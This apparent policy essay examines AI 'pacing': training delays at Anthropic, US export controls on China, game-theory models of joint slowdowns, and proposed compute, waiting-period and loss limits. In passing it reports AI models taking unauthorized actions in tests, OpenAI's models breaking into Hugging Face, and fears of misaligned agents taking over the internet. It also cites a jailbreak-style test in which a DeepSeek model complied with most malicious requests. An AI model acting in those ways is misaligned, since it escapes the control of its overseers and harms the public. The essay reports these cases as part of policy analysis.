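This is because Anthropic delayed a training run, not the research that improves training runs. During the six-week delay, its researchers can keep testing algorithms and preparing tasks for reinforcement learning, and the chips reserved for the run can do other work. When the run starts in January, it will use a better method than it would have in November. The model will arrive late but should be more capable than the one originally planned.

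The company loses some of the new model's help with research. A calculation much cruder than Lifland's model shows how small that loss can be. Suppose research would go s times as fast with the new model as with the one already in use. Going without the new model for 42 days then sets research back by 42 × (1 − 1/s) days. The loss is a little over two days if the new model would speed research up by 6%, 14 days if it would speed research up by 50%, and 21 days if it would double the speed. The same six-week delay would therefore matter much more later on, when AI models do most of the research and each new one is a big improvement on the last.

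The 14-day wait affects research more directly because it delays each new model's use in capability research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a similar test with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The total exceeds 14 days because each model helps build the next, so the delays accumulate. It isn't much longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

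*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would gain about a year. Unlike Anthropic's six-week delay, which lets capability research continue, the cap would restrict the research itself.

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so they aren't independent. Lifland says his figures for waiting periods are highly uncertain. The group also favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But whatever the details of the model, a company that delays one step of a process while the other steps continue will lose less time than the delay lasts.

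Anthropic's delay gains more than two or three days of safety. Amodei's main purpose was to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and a company can do much of that work while its capability research continues. If the next model would have been easy to steal in November and is hard to steal in January, the delay has protected far more of the lead than it used up. The estimate for the training delay also leaves out the staff Anthropic moved to safety and security, whose work might matter more than the delay, especially since the transfers are meant to last.

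Amodei is right that six weeks is a long time for a company to go without its next product when its rival releases one every few months. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic's research will be only days behind where it would have been, so the company has risked some of its commercial lead but very little of its lead in capability.

### How willing have the leaders been?

The delays have grown from days to weeks, and no accident prompted the latest one. OpenAI and Anthropic have given up sales, left training runs idle and moved good engineers off their products. Competition has not made every such sacrifice impossible.

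These sacrifices are still much smaller than those in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, which has the leading company stop raising general capability altogether and use most of a lead of up to 12 months. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stopped all its capability research for even a week, as far as their own accounts show. Axios reported in August and September that both were slowing some work "but neither is stopping".

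Anthropic's conduct in the spring of 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of whether companies would do more for safety if their leads were longer. With Mythos Preview, it had perhaps the largest lead any single company held that year, possibly up to two months. It used the time to keep the model from the general public and give selected organizations a chance to secure their software. But it kept developing more capable models, and by July its newer Mythos 5 was taking unauthorized actions in tests. This is a single case, and two months is a short lead, so it can't show what a company would do with a year.

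A harder test would be whether a company keeps waiting while a rival passes it. The summer pauses did not test this, because the two closest competitors slowed down together. The November delay might, if OpenAI trains its next model while Anthropic is still improving its security. Amodei has said Anthropic would postpone the run again if necessary. He has also written that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe safe AI was impossible to build.

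OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day as Amodei that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it. They also argued that developers need shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. Both companies now say they are willing to slow down, but they want their rivals to do the same if the slowdown lasts more than a few weeks.

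## Can export controls and more computing power protect the lead?

OpenAI and Anthropic want their rivals to slow down with them, but no American law can make a Chinese company do so. The US government can restrict Chinese developers' access to the chips they use to train models. Since 2022 it has done this through export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as half of a strategy, with the other half being to build more compute in America and its partner countries. Supporters argue that if China falls far enough behind, the United States can be careful without losing its lead.

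### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes this case with two scenarios. In one, the US government tightens its controls and curbs distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the government leaves the gaps in its rules open. Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

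Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have the talent, data and energy to compete but too few chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Like Epoch AI, it doubts that better algorithms can make up for the shortage of chips. Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and distilling American models. In one case, prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

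Anthropic expects a close race to push companies into releasing models before testing them properly and to make governments afraid to regulate. As evidence that some competitors are careless, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In US government tests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason not to want such developers to lead, but they don't show that a longer national lead would make American companies more careful.

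### How compute could pay for caution

Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought, asks more directly whether the United States could slow down without too much harm to its national security. The slowdown he considers would limit the compute that companies use for research but let them keep selling their existing models. He assumes the safety benefits rather than assessing them.

He thinks a steadier pace may lose little time, because rushing causes accidents. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it had notified more than 100 organizations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these problems. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft.

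The main argument is that the United States has much more compute than China. Parrack puts the ratio at about nine to one, and considers this advantage worth far more than a few months' lead in research. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Dan Wang's article in Freedom Frequency put the ratio at seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an earlier version of the argument, put it at ten to one.

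More chips speed up research because a company can run more experiments at once and, increasingly, more AI researchers. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes a company's research 1.9 times as fast is close to a square root:

speed ratio ≈ (compute ratio)<sup>0.5</sup>

The exponent is below one because simultaneous experiments can't build on each other's results. It should rise as AI models take over from human researchers, since the chips will then run the researchers as well as the experiments. With an exponent of 0.75, the same advantage in compute would make research about 2.6 times as fast.

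Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each devote half their compute to research. The American company could cut its share to about 14%, close to the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean studied, and still keep pace. At 29%, it would have twice the Chinese company's research compute and progress about 1.4 times as fast, while leaving 71% of its compute for safety, security and customers.

Parrack adds that the United States would keep an advantage even if China's models caught up, because it could run nine times as many copies. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left over as China. It could run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defenders missed.

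### Pooling, failed controls and an accidental loss

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies stay separate. If America has nine times China's compute, a company with a ninth of the American total has only as much as all of China. By the estimates behind *AI 2027*, OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's compute, less than RAND's figure for China. Parrack answers that each leading American company could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. This seems too optimistic. Half of China's compute is an eighteenth of America's, so a company with a fifth of the American total would need more than a quarter of its chips to match it, and a company with a tenth would need more than half. America's advantage is large enough to beat a pooled Chinese project comfortably only if American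 companies pool their compute too.

Another danger is that export controls fail while the United States is going slowly. In that case, a cap on research compute has an advantage over a pause that uses up months of lead, because companies still have the chips and can put them back into research within days. But the chips help only while American companies have more of them than their counterparts. If the national ratio fell from nine to three and the ratio between companies fell in proportion, an American company would have about 1.2 times its counterpart's compute and do research only 8% faster.

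The United States might also fall behind by accident, perhaps by misjudging China's progress. That would be fairly harmless now, because with research 1.9 times as fast, an American company three months behind would catch up in a little over three months. But Parrack's 1.9 assumes equally capable models. If, during takeoff, the Chinese company's better models doubled the speed of its own research, the American company would keep falling further behind despite its chips, and the loss of the lead could be permanent.

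If American research were really 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the lead over China should have grown by about 11 months a year, but nothing like that has happened so far. Either compute speeds up research less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese developers make up the difference by copying. He believes they copy a great deal, so his conclusion depends at least as much on stopping theft and distillation as on having more chips.

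### Does a shortage of chips hold followers back?

The narrow gaps of recent years look like evidence that more computing power doesn't protect the lead. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and its speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is ten times that.

RAND explains that a country with much less total compute can still build a few strong models, because frontier training takes only a fraction of a developer's compute. The shortage instead limits how many approaches the country can try, how many companies it can sustain and how many customers it can serve.

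National totals also overstate any one company's disadvantage. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a company with 3.5 times less compute should be about 11 months behind. The measured gap is three to eight months. If copying and ingenuity explain the difference, they would be worth about as much to Chinese developers as 1.4 to 2.5 times more compute. That is a useful gain, but it leaves most of the expected lag in place if the gap is eight months, and much less of it if the gap is three.

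Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the capability gap between the US and China has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has too. Some people in China expect both gaps to widen. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between the two countries may be growing, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese executives have an interest in getting those chips, but anyone short of chips would have the same interest.

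Chinese companies can't easily replace American chips with their own. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that chip quality was not the main obstacle. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast by mid-2025. Huawei's 910B was about a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 and cost about a third as much.

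The shortage is mainly of quantity. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of these chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million of its own, mostly slower models designed to comply with the controls. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, can't buy the best manufacturing equipment, and fewer than half of its advanced chips worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Huawei's software was also unstable and poorly documented. More than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 that Blablová and Rahman examined were trained on Western hardware. They expected these problems to hold China back for at least the rest of the decade, but thought Chinese developers could train frontier models on domestic chips at a higher cost.

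### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, American law restricted the sale of chips to Chinese companies but not those companies' use of chips over the internet. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asia. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs the controls, announced a rule to stop companies from avoiding them this way.

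*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule also restricts chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

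Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. This is about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or 330 of its newer B200s. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1, on 512 chips about as fast as H100s, would have stayed below this threshold, but training a large base model today would exceed it.

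The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If each release still brought a full year's progress, the average gap would grow by only three months, because Moonshot's latest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If each release improved only as much as before, Moonshot would progress at half speed and fall about six months further behind every year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months under the combined pressure of chip controls, immature domestic chips and the crackdown on distillation.

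Moonshot is unlikely to lose all its computing power at once. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, note that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, very roughly a million chips, have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Most of that mismatch could be innocent, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. The prices are harder to explain innocently, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is more than ordinary servers cost.

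If this is right, China's narrow gap is weaker evidence against export controls than it seems, because Chinese developers had more compute than the rules allowed. Their extra compute is also evidence that the government enforced the rules badly.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how much policy could change the US advantage in compute. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms, including what those firms rent abroad.

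| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and rental | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group estimates that the 2027 ratio would be six without the strict controls, so the controls would double it to 12. If Amodei's guess about costs is right, each doubling adds six months to a lead. Strict controls alone would then extend a lead of three to eight months to between 9 and 14 months. Ending all copying would give a lead of about 11 months, and doing both would give about 17. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is therefore plausible, but the lead would be comfortably within that range only if both policies worked. The controls would also take time to have an effect, because Chinese developers would keep the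 chips they already have.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which would profit from selling to China, is among those who argue that tighter controls would only push China to build its own industry faster. If controls do make Chinese production grow faster, the fair comparison for 2030 is between strict controls with fast growth and loose controls with slow growth, and the ratio is five in both cases. Strict controls would still give the United States a much larger advantage in 2027. The value of that advantage depends on whether the dangerous period comes in the next few years or in the 2030s. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is a muddled compromise between strict and loose controls.

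### Who would slow down?

Even if chip controls on China work and the American lead grows to 18 months, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be only weeks apart, so neither could stop for long on its own. The controls may make American companies more secure against foreign competitors without making them any less afraid of each other.

Anthropic's paper doesn't describe anyone using the lead to slow down. In its hopeful scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI, strengthen their cyber defences and sell American models abroad. Several of those aims give a government reason to keep the lead. The waiting-period law that Amodei has since asked for would use up some of it.

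A national lead could still help indirectly. The usual argument against regulation is that China would win, which is much less convincing when China is 18 months behind. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and its allies reason that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. Export controls would make regulation easier to pass, but Congress or the administration would still have to act.

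Lifland and colleagues think domestic regulation would slow Chinese developers somewhat, as export controls do, because slower American companies would leave them less to copy. They drafted their proposals in less than a week and call them tentative, but their point suggests that domestic limits would reduce the American lead less than it first appears. Parrack's cap has to bind every leading American company, since a company that adopted it alone would give its domestic rivals the advantage in research speed that the United States is supposed to have over China.

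### Rivalry and leverage

Some critics think export controls help cause the race they are meant to help the United States win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls partly to the belief that whichever country first builds something like AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the Chinese government sees the United States acting on that belief, it has reason to adopt it too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. China might retaliate, put more effort into theft, or pool its compute, and any of these would shorten the lead.

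Supporters of controls reply that China has little reason to accept limits on a race it expects to win or draw. Anthropic writes that talks on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Opponents of tighter controls argue that the United States has more leverage if China depends on American chips, because China then has more to lose. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the United States to keep its lead and also to use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare joint guidelines and ways of verifying them.

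The reply is convincing only if the United States would relax the controls in return for something. If Chinese officials believe the controls are permanent, they gain nothing by agreeing to limits and may as well invest in their own chips. Some critics would therefore offer an agreement first and tighten controls if China refused. That order makes the purpose of the controls clearer, but it gives China time to stockpile chips during the talks. Controls already exist, so the practical choice is whether to attach conditions for lifting them. There is reason to do so soon. By Rhodium Group's figures, the American advantage under strict controls would fall from twelvefold in 2027 to fivefold in 2030 if China's chip production grows quickly.

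## Can rivals slow down together instead?

If rivals slow down together, none gains on the others, so the length of the lead matters much less. As the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic closed in 2026, people who wanted more time for safety turned from hoping for one careful leader to asking for limits on every developer at once. They call this pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability, without stopping all AI work. A shared limit is difficult because each company has to believe that the others are really slowing down.

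### From an open letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a call for international action. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signers wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They wrote that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

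Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He had since become convinced that AI needed to slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's models but more capable could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

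His plan has three steps, which he did not expect to happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

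Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 12 September that Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon supported it too.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the main objection a few days earlier, saying that if China pulled away from the United States in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). If China won't pause, an American slowdown could bring about the outcome he fears. Later in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. But Trump said he was reluctant to add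 guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes its four layers of protection: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. The companies had agreed on audits within weeks of Amodei's essay, but not on the pace of development, which the accord does not mention.

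### When would profit-seeking rivals slow down by themselves?

Companies might slow down without a government forcing them to, since a catastrophe would ruin them too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when that shared interest is strong enough to slow them down. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one, and can change it at any time. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g, below one. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

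Until then, a firm earns e<sup>αA − βB</sup>, where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The firms care only about profit. They can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does.

Racing adds 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down reduces the firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α. The result depends on how these two amounts compare with λ, a measure of the danger of racing.

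| Danger of racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race |
| λ between the two amounts | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Both can pace, and a race at all times is no longer stable |

In the middle case, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to pace alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. By their formulas, a firm level with its rival is worth 0.40 if both pace forever and 0.34 if both race.

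A firm with a lead has more to lose by slowing down. In the pacing strategy, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader may slow to the speed of safety progress and let the follower catch up, after which both move at that speed. In the example, a leader with a small lead is worth about 0.37 if it does this and the follower then slows down as well. If the follower keeps racing, the leader is worth only 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. So the leader will give up its lead only if it trusts the follower to stop racing at the right moment. With a lead about three times as large, the same formulas show that waiting is worth less than racing even if the follower can be trusted. A leader also keeps racing if safety is already too far behind.

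If the model is right, a company with a lead of only a few weeks would lose little by giving it up in a joint slowdown. The small leads that weakened the original plan could therefore make cooperation easier.

Whether the firms can see each other's progress matters a great deal. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay of L between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the other can respond. In the middle range of danger, pacing is then sustainable only if L is short enough. Such delays do happen, as when Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Evaluators inside each company could shorten the time that models stay hidden from rivals by reporting on them before release.

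The model is much simpler than reality. There are more than two frontier developers, safety research doesn't advance at a fixed speed, and nobody knows the value of λ. A chief executive who thinks the danger is small will see no reason to slow down. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also ignore the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Firms that cared about that harm would find pacing easier.

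### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Gan, whose estimates of a pause's value appear earlier, applied his takeoff model to three competing companies. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a prize, which represents commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have.

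Two forces make the companies go faster than they would if they decided together. Each counts only a third of the danger it adds, because it bears only its own share of the loss. Each also hopes to take the prize from the others, though somebody will win it however fast they go. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

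Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (a measure of impatience), κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies and Gan's other values, the total is about 8.3% a month. A rule that delayed all three equally would need a reduction of only 0.25%, because it would leave their odds of winning unchanged.

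| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets every company's share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69 points that a common rule would achieve. That share depends on the order of the changes, because the two forces multiply each other. If each company first had to count all the danger its own research adds, the risk would fall to 33% with the contest still running, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the gap. The average over both orders is 65%. The share also depends on the risk at full speed. If that were 25%, removing the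 contest first would close 69% of the gap, and the average would be 44%. Gan also chose κ so that racing companies would use half their compute for research, which builds some of the contest's importance into the result.

The finding about restraint by one company is more useful for judging the original plan. If one company alone adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve, even though the careful company has given up nearly all its capability research.

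The White House accord does little in this model because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. Audits might lead companies to spend more on safety. When Gan raises the share of compute for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk falls to 54%, even though the companies feel safer and race harder, putting all the remaining 75% into capability research.

Gan finds one arrangement that would slow companies down without a rule on speed. If every company published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would be adding to a danger they all shared equally. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the findings.

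The two models seem to disagree about voluntary agreements. Gan concludes that a pledge to slow down would not hold even at a 75% risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that high danger can make firms hold back without government intervention. The results differ mainly because Gan's companies fix their research shares in advance and can't react if another breaks the pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond by racing, and that threat deters both from racing first. Real companies can react, but often late and with poor information, so whether a joint slowdown would last depends heavily on how well outsiders can check it.

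### What would the limits be, and how would anyone check them?

Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a federal law with five parts. Three would let outsiders see what companies are doing, through risk assessments for each new frontier model, mandatory testing, and embedded evaluators. The other two would restrain development directly, with a waiting period for new models and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the law should set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability.

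Lifland supports all three measures for outside scrutiny and agrees that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. But he expects endless dispute over which models are dangerous, because the science of assessing risk is immature. His group prefers limits on things inspectors can count. The table compares the waiting period with two other proposals.

| Limit | Estimated delay | What outsiders must check |
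|---|---|---|
| No more than 15% of compute for capability research | About a year | What each company's chips are doing |
| New models can't help build stronger ones for 60 to 90 days | About two months to full automation of AI research | When each model was ready and which models do the research |
| No training beyond an agreed level of pretraining loss | Until developers reach an agreed safety milestone | The loss of each model, measured in the same way everywhere |

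Larsen and Dean propose the 15% cap. Their example company spends about two thirds of its compute on capability research, and the cap would shift most of that compute to customers and safety work. Gan's formula gives a somewhat shorter delay than theirs, about seven months if research is cut from 50% to 15% of compute at the start of an 18-month takeoff. The difference may come from Larsen and Dean's higher initial share and earlier start, in January 2027.

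To check the cap, each company would log every job its chips run, including who owns it, how long it takes and what data it uses. It would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify them. Sorting is the hard part, because much safety work also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any job with a capability benefit as capability research. A company could still mislabel jobs or use chips outside the system.

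They think a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%. Its research would then be about 18% faster than the cap allows, by the rough square-root rule relating compute to research speed. That would be a meaningful advantage over an honest rival, but most of the slowdown would remain.

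Amodei's waiting period targets recursive self-improvement more directly. A model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones could not help develop future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that the rule, if it started in January 2027, would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians with wide ranges.

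Company logs could show which model each research job used. Deciding which models have to wait would be harder. Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only significant ones. A company could therefore train a series of models, each improving on the last by too little to count as significant, and use every one immediately.

Pachocki's proposal would limit the models themselves. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their chains of thought. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average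 of −ln p, so a better model has a lower loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. At that level, the model is on average about as unsure of the next token as of a coin toss.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it ignores reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Second, a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement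 learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Third, companies could use the delay to find better training methods, and progress might then jump once the limit was lifted.

Loss per token is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

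A company could also game the measure by building a model that predicts ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model built without the letter Z. Inspectors would therefore need test passages that companies had not seen and access to models before reinforcement learning, and that later training would need a separate limit. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a larger system.

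### How much time is enough?

The estimates above range from a couple of months to about a year. Whether that is enough time depends on how hard alignment is, which supporters of pacing disagree about more than anything else.

Amodei writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, but notes that Amodei never says so explicitly. Amodei wants talks with China, but as one part of a plan whose other parts can go ahead without them. In his September essay, he valued even one or two extra years highly because current models give researchers so much to study.

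Lifland and his colleagues think it will take many years to make the risk very small. They don't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI doing much of the research. If they are right, no lead is long enough. They expect China to catch up about a year after the US halts development, so an agreement with China would have to provide the rest of the time.

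Gan's figures are closer to Lifland's view. His common rule lengthens the takeoff by 51 months, and if the delay can't exceed 12 months, the risk is still 47%. But this is weak support, because Gan took his main inputs from the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that companies use the compute they save to serve customers, not to do safety research.

The disagreement about time leads to opposite advice about what to do first. Lifland's group would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to give up AI's benefits.

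Fudenberg and Koh describe *AI 2040*, in which the two governments make a ten-year deal, as one of two proposals that would sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. In their own model, the fear of a renewed race similarly keeps both firms slow, but the punishment is far milder. Threatening data centres deters cheating only if each side can detect it early and believes the other would act, and a false alarm could be very dangerous.

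Current diplomacy is far from this. In November, Bessent described a new dialogue with China in which the two countries would exchange ways of testing models before release and alert each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international restraint. But it points out that frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control if they ever agree to slow down.

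### The case against pacing

Bessent's worry about China is still the most politically powerful objection. Amodei answers, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This answer is fairly good for a delay of a few months, provided that export controls and security remain effective, but it can't justify slowing down alone for many years.

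Other critics distrust the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leading company, and some limits would favor it more than others. For example, a cap on the share of compute used for research would still let the company with the most chips do the most research. A small developer trying to catch up would reasonably see such a cap as protecting the incumbents.

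Agreements among competitors may also violate competition law, even when their purpose is safety. Gan thinks regulators could distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Government rules would avoid some legal risk, though companies could lobby for rules that favour them.

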